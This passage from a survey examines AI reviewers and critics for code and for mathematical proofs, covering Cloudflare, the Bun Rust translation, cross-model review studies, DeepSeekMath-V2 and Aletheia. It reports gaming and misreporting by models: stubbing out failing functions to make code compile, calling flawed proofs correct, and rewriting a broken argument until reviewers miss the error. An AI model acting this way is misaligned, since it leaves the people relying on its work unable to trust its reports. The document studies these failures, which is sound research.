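The specialists can also open the surrounding files, where they would find error handling that the changed lines don't show. The coordinator then filters their findings. Any of these changes could have reduced the noise, so the account doesn't show that seven instances do better than one with a careful prompt and access to the same files.

### A month of reviews

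Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests. Half of the reviews took less than 3 minutes and 39 seconds. The average review cost $1.19, for a total of about $156,000 for the month, or a little over $3 per merge request. These figures leave out Kimi K2.5, which runs on the company's own service and which Cloudflare counts as free. The coordinator wrote about half of all the text the models produced.

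The reviews contained 159,103 findings, or about 1.2 per review. The table shows the findings of the seven specialists, with the critical share calculated from the published counts.

| Reviewer | Findings | Critical | Share critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code quality | 74,898 | 6,460 | 8.6% |
| Documentation | 26,432 | 155 | 0.6% |
| Performance | 14,615 | 65 | 0.4% |
| Security | 11,985 | 484 | 4.0% |
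| Engineering rules | 9,654 | 224 | 2.3% |
| AGENTS.md | 6,878 | 18 | 0.3% |
| Releases | 745 | 19 | 2.6% |

The specialists' findings add up to 145,207, and the rest may come from the general reviewer that reads small changes. By Cloudflare's own count, the code quality reviewer's share of critical findings is more than twice the security reviewer's, although Cloudflare writes that the security reviewer has the highest share. There are probably far fewer distinct faults than findings, because the system repeats an unfixed finding at every new review.

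Cloudflare describes the system's accuracy as impressive but doesn't report how many findings were correct. The closest substitute is the number of overrides. Engineers used "break glass" 288 times, or on 0.6% of merge requests, but most merge requests had no block to override. The specialists made 7,425 critical findings, so even if each had blocked a different merge request, engineers would have overridden about 4% of the blocks. Some overrides were probably for urgent repairs rather than responses to wrong findings, but engineers can also close a finding they consider wrong by replying to it, which the count leaves out. The override rate therefore shows that engineers tolerated the system, but it doesn't measure how often the findings were correct.

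The company doesn't treat the system as a replacement for human review. The model reviewers lack information about why a program was designed the way it was, can't confirm that every other program relying on a changed interface still works, and often miss bugs that depend on the exact timing of events.

Cloudflare also doesn't report how much of the reviewed code a model wrote, so its figures can't show whether a model reviews code worse when the same model wrote it. In the next case, the same model wrote and reviewed the code.

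### The translation of Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and memory errors had caused many crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner describes how he had a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

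His account does describe instances that review one another. For each of the 1,448 Zig files, the work went as follows.

1. One instance, the implementer, wrote the Rust version.
2. Two reviewers, each with its own context, compared it with the Zig original and with two written guides, one on translating Zig patterns and one on when the program should release each piece of memory. Their only job was to find reasons why the code would fail.
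3. Another instance, the fixer, applied their suggestions.

Sumner tried this on three files before running it on the rest, with up to about 64 instances working at once. He then used the same division of labour to repair compiler errors, crashes and failing tests.

Sumner also used the reviewers to enforce rules. When he asked for every part of the program to compile, some instances replaced the functions that failed with empty stubs, and others wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and he reports that both habits stopped within a few hours.

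Two reviewers had read every line of the first translation, but none of it worked yet. Sumner had forbidden the instances to run the compiler because it would have slowed everyone down, so the failure reflects less badly on the reviewers than it otherwise would. Once he had untangled the dependencies between parts of the program, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Bun's existing tests then provided a second external check. They are written in TypeScript, so they worked on the Rust version too. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the translation when all the tests passed, and reports that he skipped and deleted none.

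Users later found faults that had got past the reviewers and the tests. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, all since fixed, in which something that worked before the translation failed after it. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig code passed an operation to a function called "assert", so the operation always ran. The almost identical Rust line used "debug_assert!", which the compiler removes from release builds together with the operation inside it. Live reloading of web pages then broke for some users, although it worked in the developers' own builds.

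Another regression was easier to see in the code. The translation set a limit to 64, with a comment that this was a placeholder until a later phase, while the original used a much larger number. The placeholder was never replaced, and large projects hit the limit.

At Anthropic's public prices, the work would have cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. The result is in wide use. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about these tools, found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code. The case shows that a model with reviewers, a compiler and a very large set of tests can complete such a job. How much the reviewers contributed is unclear, because no comparable translation was done without them and Sumner doesn't report how many faults they found.

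Sumner separates the implementer's context from the reviewers' because he thinks an author, whether a person or Claude, wants to see the work accepted. Danjou, in *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee*, is less confident about the separation. He has several agents look for faults in each of his changes from different angles, but notes that they share a base model and therefore its blind spots. He uses them anyway because an author has to get everything right, while a reviewer only has to find one thing worth a second look. He admits he can't prove that they catch more than he would, and he relies on his tests and his own final pass. Experiments are needed to determine whether a fresh context is enough or a different model is necessary.

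### A new session or a new model

Some evidence suggests that models judge their own code more accurately in a new context. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models repair faults from real software projects and rate the correctness of each repair from 0 to 10. They compared ratings given in a new context with ratings given in the conversation where the model had written the repair. A repair that passed the tests had a 0.99 chance of being rated higher than one that failed when the model rated them in a new context. The chance fell to 0.92 when the model gave the rating in its next turn, and to 0.89 when it gave the rating in the same reply as the repair. Ratings given in the original conversation were higher mostly for repairs that were wrong.

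The position of the text in the conversation seems to cause this effect. Telling a model that it had written the repair did not produce the effect. The size of the effect on code is less certain, because Khullar and colleagues describe the comparison in two ways. According to their main text, the model that wrote the repair also rated it in a new context, but according to the caption of the figure for this comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code. If the caption is right, part of the difference may come from changing the model.

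*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compares both remedies. It reuses the test material from *Cross-Context Review*, discussed in the first section: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6 and each containing five planted errors. Song tested ten kinds of review three times on each artifact, for 900 sessions in total. Some reviewers saw only the artifact, while others also saw the request that produced it.

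The scores are again F1 values. The table also shows the two measures used to calculate them, precision (the share of objections that match a planted error) and recall (the share of planted errors found).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a text has five errors and a reviewer makes five objections, two of them correct, then precision, recall and F1 are all 40%. If the reviewer finds the same two errors but makes ten objections, precision falls to 20% and F1 to 27%.

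| Reviewer | Saw the request | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | yes | 32.3% | 28.6% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | no | 32.1% | 27.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 29.0% | 29.2% | 29.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | no | 28.6% | 31.5% | 27.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, same session | yes | 27.1% | 26.2% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | no | 27.0% | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 26.8% | 30.6% | 24.9% |
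| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | 24.0% | 35.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session as subagent | yes | 23.8% | 27.4% | 21.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, second pass in same session | yes | 21.7% | 21.0% | 22.7% |

Song compared each of the other nine conditions with the fresh session without the request. Only the second pass in the same session differed significantly (p = 0.011, corrected for multiple comparisons). GPT-5.4's 3.7-point lead could be chance. With 30 artifacts, the test could also easily miss a real difference of that size, so the result doesn't show that these reviewers are equally good.

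The second pass may have scored poorly partly because of its prompt, which told the reviewer that it might have missed something and asked it to concentrate on parts it hadn't mentioned before. Those instructions encourage new objections to correct code, and may also discourage the reviewer from listing errors it had already found.

The order was different for code alone, where the fresh session of Claude scored 40.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 37.2% with the request and 29.8% without it. GPT-5.4 made up for this on the tutorials, where it scored about 41% or 42% and the fresh session scored 24.5%. Each figure is an average over ten artifacts, and Song did not test the differences for significance, but the results don't support the idea that code in particular needs a reviewing model from another developer.

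A reviewer that is a different model also raises its own kind of wrong objection. Song attributes 9.4% of the outside reviewers' wrong objections to gaps in their knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool did not exist.

### Two reviews from different models

Two reviewers with similar scores may still find different errors, in which case a developer gains by using both. In the first run of Song's study, the fresh session of Claude matched 56 of the 150 planted errors, and GPT-5.4, also working without the request, matched 64. Both matched 35 of the same errors, so together they covered 56 + 64 − 35 = 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh-session reviews by Claude covered 64, or 42.7%, a significant difference (p = 0.006).

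But GPT-5.4 had matched 64 errors by itself, as many as two reviews by Claude together, so the mixed pair may have done better because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. To test this, the pair can be compared with two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 artifacts where all the sessions worked, the mixed pair covered 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews covered 76. That lead of 4.1 percentage points is not significant, and the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 10.

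The headline figures also come from the best runs. Claude's three fresh-session runs matched 56, 37 and 29 errors. Depending on the runs chosen, the mixed pair covered between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and two reviews by Claude covered between 30.0% and 42.7%. The mixed pair's advantage over two reviews by Claude looks fairly stable, though its coverage varies with the runs chosen. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised coverage by only 1.3 points.

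Using two reviewers increases coverage, but the developer has to read both lists of objections, and well over half of the objections in every condition failed to match a planted error. Song reports no precision for the pairs. Some of the unmatched objections may be right, since the scoring counts a real fault that wasn't planted as a false alarm.

Several weaknesses limit what the study can establish. Song is its only author, and the artifacts and the results for Claude come from his earlier preprints, which have not been peer reviewed. The records of Claude's reviews don't include the model's raw output. Song excluded one run because 92% of its objections appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, and he describes the remaining records as unverified.

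A program matched the reviewers' objections with planted errors, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. It can credit an objection that names the right line for the wrong reason. The artifacts are in Korean and the program looks for Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English. If the program missed correct objections in those reviews, the results understate Claude's performance and overstate the mixed pair's advantage. The design also can't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a stronger one, because each level of strength had only one outside reviewer.

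Song repeated the comparison on published results from an older test of error detection. The mixed pair covered 0.5 points more than two reviews by the same model, a difference well within the margin of error. That test used models from early 2024 and a different kind of task, so it is only weak evidence against the main result.

### Shared errors and a taste for one's own text

A second model helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. *Correlated errors in large language models*, a 2025 study by Kim, Garg and colleagues that Song summarises, found that different models' mistakes are often related. The study covered over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they picked randomly among the three wrong answers to a four-option question,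 they would match a third of the time. The overlap was greater between larger and more accurate models, so it may grow as models improve.

Choosing the same wrong option is not quite the same as overlooking the same fault in a program, and Song's counts are more direct evidence of shared oversights. If the two reviewers in the first run had found errors independently, they would have had about 24 in common (56 × 64 / 150) and found 96 between them. They had 35 in common and found 85. Easy errors explain part of this overlap, since any competent reviewer finds them. Two runs of the same model still overlapped more than runs of different models did, with 52% of the errors found by either run appearing in both, against 37% to 46%. A different developer's model is at best a partly independent reviewer. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that do research, reaches a similar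 view of mixed panels of judges and predicts that their independence will shrink as models become more alike.

Developers also worry that a model will be lenient towards its own text. Zheng and colleagues had documented "self-enhancement effects" in models acting as judges by 2023, according to Khullar and colleagues. In a 2024 paper, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed that GPT-4 can recognise its own text and linked this ability to a preference for that text. Later work traced the preference to familiarity, finding that a model gives higher scores to text it finds predictable, which includes its own. A fresh session would not remove this kind of bias, because it depends on the text rather than the conversation.

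More recent work has weakened the case that models are biased towards their own text. A strong model may prefer its own answers to a weak model's because they are better, and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises the early studies, including that of Panickssery and colleagues, for not separating this from bias. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text in earlier data on how models choose between texts.

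Of these tests, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) is the closest to reviewing. Models reviewed scientific papers with planted errors, and a panel of judge models from several developers decided whether each review had found the error. On papers in both astrophysics and machine learning, the judges did not favour reviews by models from their own developer enough to inflate the results. The judges had little room for taste because they were checking whether a review mentioned a known error. A model asked whether code is good has more, so giving the reviewer a specific question to answer is probably safer.

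### Every pairing of two coding models

A stronger test of same-model and cross-model review needs each model to serve as both writer and reviewer. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (the latter in OpenAI's coding tool Codex) this way on 116 medium or hard programming contest problems, all published after the models' training data ended. The writer produced a program. The reviewer saw the problem and the program, could not run anything, and had to return either the original program or a corrected one. Hidden tests, rather than a model or keyword matcher, determined whether each program was correct.

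Working alone, Claude solved 106 of the problems (91.4%) and GPT-5.5 solved 83 (71.6%). The repair and damage rates in the table follow from the published counts and correspond to dr and fb in the formula from the first section.

| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong programs repaired (dr) | Correct programs spoiled (fb) | Right after review | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 (79%) | 5 of 83 (6%) | 89.7% | $0.44 |
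| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 (64%) | 6 of 83 (7%) | 84.5% | $0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 106 (3%) | 91.4% | $0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 13 of 106 (12%) | 82.8% | $0.38 |

Both reviewers significantly improved GPT-5.5's programs. Claude's review of its own programs did not change the overall results, and GPT-5.5's review of Claude's programs made them significantly worse. The break-even accuracy for GPT-5.5 reviewing Claude is about 71%, far below Claude's initial 91.4%. This figure is rough because Claude left only ten wrong programs to repair.

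Both mixed pairs scored between the two models working alone. Claude reviewing GPT-5.5 came within two problems of Claude alone, but cost nearly twice as much ($0.44 against $0.23). A developer with access to both models would therefore have done better to give Claude the task without a review. GitHub's figures for Rubber Duck, in the previous section, don't include the critic's score working alone, so readers can't tell whether the same was true there. The result also fits an earlier finding by Olausson and colleagues, cited by Xiang and colleagues, that repair works best when the repairing model is stronger than the one that wrote the code.

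Whether the reviewer was a different model seems to have mattered much less than how strong the models were. Claude did only six problems better than GPT-5.5 at reviewing GPT-5.5's programs, and Xiang and colleagues list no significance test for that difference. Each model also broke a larger share of the other's correct programs than of its own. The counts are small, but this pattern would fit Song's finding that outside reviewers object to things they don't know.

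GPT-5.5 improved from 71.6% to 84.5% when it reviewed itself, so a model can sometimes correct its own work. Xiang and colleagues think the amount of checking during the first attempt explains the gain. GPT-5.5 took 39 seconds per problem and Claude took 86, so GPT-5.5 probably left more errors for a review to find. If so, a longer first attempt might have gained as much as the review did. The study didn't test this, nor did it compare the review with a second independent attempt at the same cost. At least one repair was trivial, since Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the scoring program from reading an otherwise correct answer.

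Xiang and colleagues read some of the programs to see what had gone wrong. In a typical harmful review, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method for finding a moving median with one that failed the tests. In a typical helpful review, the reviewer fixed one detail without changing the program's structure. They suggest that GPT-5.5 tends to rewrite and Claude tends to make small repairs, but they did not count how often each happened. Their table also lists GPT-5.5 as the reviewer for the problem they use as an example of Claude's restraint. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports a related tendency, called overcorrection, when models judge whether code meets its requirements.

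The prompt probably encouraged rewriting. Every reviewer had to look for inefficiencies as well as errors and produce a complete program, with no separate step for deciding whether the original needed any change. Xiang and colleagues propose adding such a step. The two deployments already separate criticism from repair. At Cloudflare, the reviewers comment and the engineer decides what to change. In the Bun translation, a separate instance applied the reviewers' suggestions, and the compiler and tests later checked the result.

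Contest problems are also much smaller than the changes in those deployments. Each is a single file with a full statement of what the program must do. The reviewers in the experiment could only read the code, so they lacked the evidence available to a reviewer that can run it or a tester that operates the finished application. Training can also change a critic's behaviour, as OpenAI attempted with CriticGPT, but the reviewers described here were general models with instructions. Among such models, the evidence best supports using a reviewer at least as strong as the writer, in a fresh session, with no power to replace working code on its own judgement.

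## Writing and checking mathematical proofs

Unlike code, a proof in ordinary mathematical language has no test to run, so a reader has to judge whether each step follows. Comparing the final answer with an answer key isn't enough, because a model can reach the right number through a faulty argument, and many problems ask for a proof rather than a number. Voting also helps little, as with plans, because correct proofs can differ.

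A critic can help because a careful reader can often point to the exact place where a proof fails. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) gave a proof-checking model examples of two kinds of flaw. One is a critical error, such as relying on the rule that if A > B and C > D, then A − C > B − D. The rule is false, since A = 5, B = 4, C = 3 and D = 1 would give 2 > 3, so every step that depends on it is unsupported. The other is a justification gap, such as swapping the order of a limit and an integral without explanation. The swap is valid under certain conditions, so showing that they hold would repair the proof.

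### Six steps to an Olympiad proof

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics contest for school students and sets six problems a year. Huang and Yang tested three models on the 2025 problems: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok-4 and OpenAI's GPT-5. In each run, the same model wrote and checked the proofs, with different instructions for each task.

1. The model writes a first solution. Its instructions put rigour above reaching an answer and tell it to present partial results if it can't find a complete proof.
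2. The model reviews its solution and tries to improve it.
3. The verifier checks the solution step by step and writes a bug report, which quotes each faulty passage, explains the fault and classifies it as a critical error or a justification gap. The verifier must not repair anything.
4. An optional further check goes through the bug report and deletes objections that are mistaken.
5. The model corrects the solution and returns it to step 3. If it disagrees with an objection, it can reword the passage to prevent the misunderstanding.
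6. The harness accepts a solution that passes the verifier five times out of five. It rejects one that still has critical errors or major gaps after many rounds.

The second step gives the model more tokens for reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call, and its first attempt nearly always used them all. Huang and Yang noticed clear improvements at this step, before the verifier had read anything, so the verifier can't account for the whole gain.

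Requiring five clean checks lets fewer errors through but also makes correct proofs less likely to pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the verifier misses the flaw in a faulty proof 30% of the time and objects to a correct proof 10% of the time. If its mistakes were independent, a faulty proof would pass all five checks only 0.2% of the time, but a correct one would pass only 59% of the time. The review in step 4 should help more correct proofs pass. In practice, one model's mistakes are not independent, so a flaw it tends to miss may pass all five checks.

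The pipeline solved five of the six problems (83.3%) with each of the three models, though Huang and Yang give the figure as 85.7%, which is six sevenths. They compared this with results from MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions. MathArena had each model write 32 solutions to every problem and choose the best for human grading. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. These scores aren't whole numbers of sixths, so they must include part marks or average several attempts, and they don't measure quite the same thing as a count of solved problems.

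The comparison also doesn't control for computation. A successful run of the pipeline takes at least seven calls (a draft, an improvement and five checks), and Huang and Yang ran it several times per problem without reporting the number of runs or tokens. Their first solutions to Problems 1 and 2 also relied on hints to use induction and analytic geometry, respectively. They later solved both without hints, using more computation.

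MathArena's own test of the pipeline is stronger evidence, because it took place after Huang and Yang released their code. On the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the pipeline and 57.7% without it. Those scores would have placed third and 92nd among the 434 human participants. The result shows that the pipeline works on new problems, but not how much the verifier contributed, because the pipeline again used more computation than the plain model.

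Huang and Yang's impression from long use is that the verifier seldom misses a critical error but sometimes flags missing justification for steps that mathematicians would consider obvious. They did not measure its error rates. All three models failed on Problem 6, which is about covering a grid with tiles. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly showed that 4,048 tiles are enough. Its argument that fewer are not enough was flawed because it treated every tile as lying entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares, but a tile can extend across both regions.

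### A model trained to admit its errors

Huang and Yang used existing models with new prompts. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model specifically to criticise and write proofs. Mathematicians first graded a sample of proofs written by a model, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with sound logic but minor errors or missing details, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. The researchers then trained a verifier by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. The verifier listed the faults in a proof and scored it, and it earned a higher reward the closer its score was to the mathematicians' grade.

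With this reward alone, a verifier that gave a bad proof the right score earned the full reward even if it had invented the faults it listed. To fix this, Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the listed faults exist and whether they justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier also supplied these quality ratings, so part of the rise may come from the verifier adapting to the meta-verifier's mistakes.

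Checking an objection is easier than finding a fault, because the checker knows where to look. Huang and Yang's review of the bug report relies on this. So does OSVerify, a more recent system in which one agent proposes errors and another validates them, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

The generator had the opposite fault. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They changed this by rewarding accurate self-assessment. If the reply has the required format, the reward is

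0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the generator's own score) × (quality of its self-analysis)

Accuracy here is 1 minus the difference between the two scores. The table shows the highest reward the generator can earn in five cases, calculated from this formula.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
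| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The generator earns a higher reward for reporting a flaw in its proof than for hiding it, and a higher one still for fixing the flaw before it replies. The reward is based on the verifier's score rather than the proof's actual correctness, so a flaw that the verifier misses does not lower the reward. Flaws in better proofs are also harder to find, so Shao and colleagues kept retraining the verifier on new proofs. They collected many analyses of each proof, had the meta-verifier confirm or reject the objections, and used the confirmed results as grades. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human graders entirely.

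For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, producing 4,096 written analyses before the first revision. The harness then paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight analyses, preferably ones that reported faults, and the model wrote a revised proof from each pair. This continued for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. The false-alarm rate must be very low for correct proofs to pass reliably. If each check independently had a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a correct proof, the proof would pass all 64 only about 4% of the time. With a 1% chance, it would pass about 53% of the time.

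DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on another. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the proofs. The developer reported these results, which reflect the combined effect of training, revision and a very large amount of computation. Average proof scores also rose as Shao and colleagues allowed the model more rounds of revision, up to eight attempts in all, but those scores came from their own verifier.

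### What Aletheia's verifier let through

Google DeepMind built Aletheia, an agent based on its Gemini Deep Think system, for research mathematics rather than contest problems, which have known solutions and short proofs. A generator proposes a solution, a verifier criticises it in ordinary language, and a reviser makes corrections. Approved solutions go straight to the output, while those with minor faults go to the reviser (Google DeepMind, 2026, diagram). The loop ends when the verifier approves a solution or the attempts run out, and Aletheia can report that it found no solution.

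Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) made checking a separate step in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*. They found that a model can recognise flaws it overlooked while writing when it is given only the finished solution, without the reasoning behind it. The model may overlook these flaws because training encouraged it to bluff, or because its long reasoning makes a wrong conclusion look well supported. This fits the evidence in the previous section on reviewing code in a fresh session.

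Google DeepMind has published unusually full counts of the errors its critic missed. In December 2025 it ran Aletheia on 700 problems from a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's open questions. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports that Aletheia returned 212 solutions as potentially correct. Mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of them and found 137 (68.5%) fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those answered the question Erdős meant to ask.

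Most wrong solutions never reached the mathematicians, so these figures don't mean that the verifier missed two thirds of all errors. At best, if Aletheia withheld no correct solutions, the loop stopped 488 of 625 failed attempts (78%). When nearly every attempt is wrong, a critic can stop most of the wrong ones and still approve more wrong solutions than right ones.

The 50 solutions that were correct but beside the point arose because some problem statements contained mistakes and others used terms with more than one accepted meaning. Aletheia hadn't received the website's definitions and often chose another meaning, which could make the problem trivial. A verifier that checks only whether the proof follows from the statement won't catch this. The team had once counted nine new results, but as people searched the literature, it reported five in January 2026 and four by March.

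The verifier did better on FirstProof, a set of ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but whose solutions they had not published. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia twice, with different base models. The table compares the results with those from Erdős's problems, FutureMath Basic (an internal set of doctoral-level exercises) and IMO-ProofBench Advanced (30 Olympiad-level problems).

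| Test | Solutions Aletheia returned | Experts' verdict on those |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems, December 2025 | 212 of 700 | 63 of 200 correct, 13 as intended |
| FirstProof, run A | 6 of 10 | 4 correct |
| FirstProof, run B | 6 of 10 | 5 correct, one of them disputed |
| FutureMath Basic | under 60% | over 82% correct |
| IMO-ProofBench Advanced | 29 of 30 | 96% score |

Google DeepMind's headline result of six out of ten problems solved counts the better of two solutions to each problem, which the team chose using its own expertise. Three of the 12 solutions Aletheia returned failed. The improvement since December is hard to interpret because both the models and the harness had changed, and because the FirstProof problems were mostly smaller steps from existing research.

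Two model critics missed an error in Aletheia's solution to Problem 7 of FirstProof. Aletheia's own verifier approved the solution from run A, and Gemini 3 Deep Think then judged it fixable and revised it. Experts later found the revised proof critically flawed. The faulty step made a claim about a geometric space using its Euler characteristic, a number that generalises counting. The claim resembles the fact that a finite set must have an even number of members if a symmetry swaps them in pairs and leaves none in place. The argument needs the space to be finite in a suitable sense, which the proof never established.

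*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that, without guidance, a checker based on GPT-5.4 was likely to miss the important error in the same proof and object instead to later errors or to an assumption that specialists accept by convention. The researchers therefore removed the later part of the proof and stated the assumption explicitly before testing the checker.

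Experts don't always agree on informal proofs. Of the seven who read run B's solution to Problem 8, five accepted it and two thought it left out too much detail, though none found an error. A model asked for a single verdict on a proof also has to decide how much detail is enough.

### Reviewers that must all agree

Aletheia works alone once it has a problem. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes another Google DeepMind system, in which a mathematician can intervene at any time. A project coordinator agrees the goals with the user and creates a workstream for each. Each workstream has its own coordinator, which assigns agents to search the literature, write code or attempt proofs, and then writes a report. Several reviewers must all approve the report before the workstream can count as complete. If the workstream coordinator can't satisfy them, it escalates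 the problem, and the user sees a warning.

These reviewers stay active across rounds and remember their earlier objections, so they can check whether a correction answers an objection. However, they lack the fresh view of a new session.

The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system on a question about groups, which are algebraic structures that capture symmetry. A list of generators and relations can define a group. He wanted to know whether every finite group has a finite list that would define an infinite group if any one relation were removed. The system began one workstream to prove this and another to disprove it. The coordinator trying to disprove it reached only a partial result, but one of its reviewers noticed a method that might prove the statement true, so the coordinator switched to proving it. A reviewer later found a gap in the resulting proof. Lackenby read the objection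 and saw how to fill the gap, and the system then wrote up a complete proof.

In this case the critic contributed both an idea and an objection, and the objection was useful even though the system couldn't repair the fault itself. This is a single success that the developers chose, and it needed an expert. Zheng and colleagues write that other users found the system less effective.

Zheng and colleagues also describe two ways the review can go wrong. Sometimes an agent can't repair an argument but keeps rewriting it until the reviewers no longer detect the error, leaving a flaw that people also find hard to see. At other times the agents never agree, and the reasoning gets worse with each revision. They call the first failure relatively rare but give no counts for either, and they don't report how often mathematicians found errors in approved work.

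On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with answers that a program can check, the AI co-mathematician solved 23 of 48 (48%), the highest score of any system as of May 2026. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, tested the system without letting its developers see the problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is based on, had scored 19% under a token limit. The co-mathematician had no token limit, 48 hours per problem, and its own tools for searching the literature and running code. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gain to these tools, the parallel workstreams and the reviews together.

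### Does a stronger model still need a critic?

Newer models solve some of these problems without such a loop. The January 2026 version of Deep Think solved Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO, which none of the three models in Huang and Yang's pipeline had solved, although the problem had been public for six months by then. That version also matched its predecessor's results on IMO-ProofBench with about a hundredth of the computation. On FirstProof, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved two of the ten problems without a special harness.

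Feng and colleagues' comparison on IMO-ProofBench gives the best evidence that a loop can still help. Aletheia scored 93% without tools, beating Deep Think with the same base model at every level of computation they tried. Some of those levels were above Aletheia's own, so more computation doesn't explain the difference. Deep Think is also a harder baseline to beat than a single plain answer, because it explores several ideas in parallel.

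The researchers also compared Aletheia with Deep Think on the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered as intended. Deep Think, with the same base model and twice the computation, solved eight. This comparison favours Aletheia because the problems were chosen from its successes. Deep Think could at best have equalled it, and any problems that only Deep Think could solve would have been left out. Given the prompts behind five research papers and a similar amount of computation, Deep Think reproduced Aletheia's contribution to three of them.

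Both tests replace Aletheia's whole harness, including the generator's instructions and the reviser. A more direct test would remove only the critic and spend the same computation on further attempts. None of the teams behind these four systems appears to have published such a test, so it is unclear how much criticism contributes to the higher scores.

The critic is more clearly useful as a filter. On FirstProof, Aletheia returned nothing for the four problems it couldn't solve. In the Erdős study, the mathematicians had 212 solutions to read instead of up to 700, though most of the 212 were still wrong. Feng and colleagues suspect that many researchers would accept fewer solutions if they were more reliable, because experts have little time to check them. Even a model that solves more problems directly would be more useful if it could identify its failed solutions.

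### Proofs that a computer checks

A proof assistant such as Lean or Coq avoids the critic's errors of judgement. The author writes the theorem and proof in a formal language, and a program accepts the proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, much as VAL checked plans. Approval by a language model is much weaker evidence that a proof is correct, even when the model records each approved step as an established fact. *Turing Agent* (2026) points out that two recent research systems, Danus and Ansatz, accept intermediate claims in this way.

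A proof assistant can serve as the critic instead of a language model. In Aria, the system described in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), one agent writes a proof and the proof assistant Coq checks it. If Coq rejects the proof, another agent receives the error message and the statement still to be proved, and tries again. Aria proved 4,257 lemmas about software this way in about 16 days, without human help. Because Coq checked each proof, the result doesn't depend on a model's assessment of its own work.

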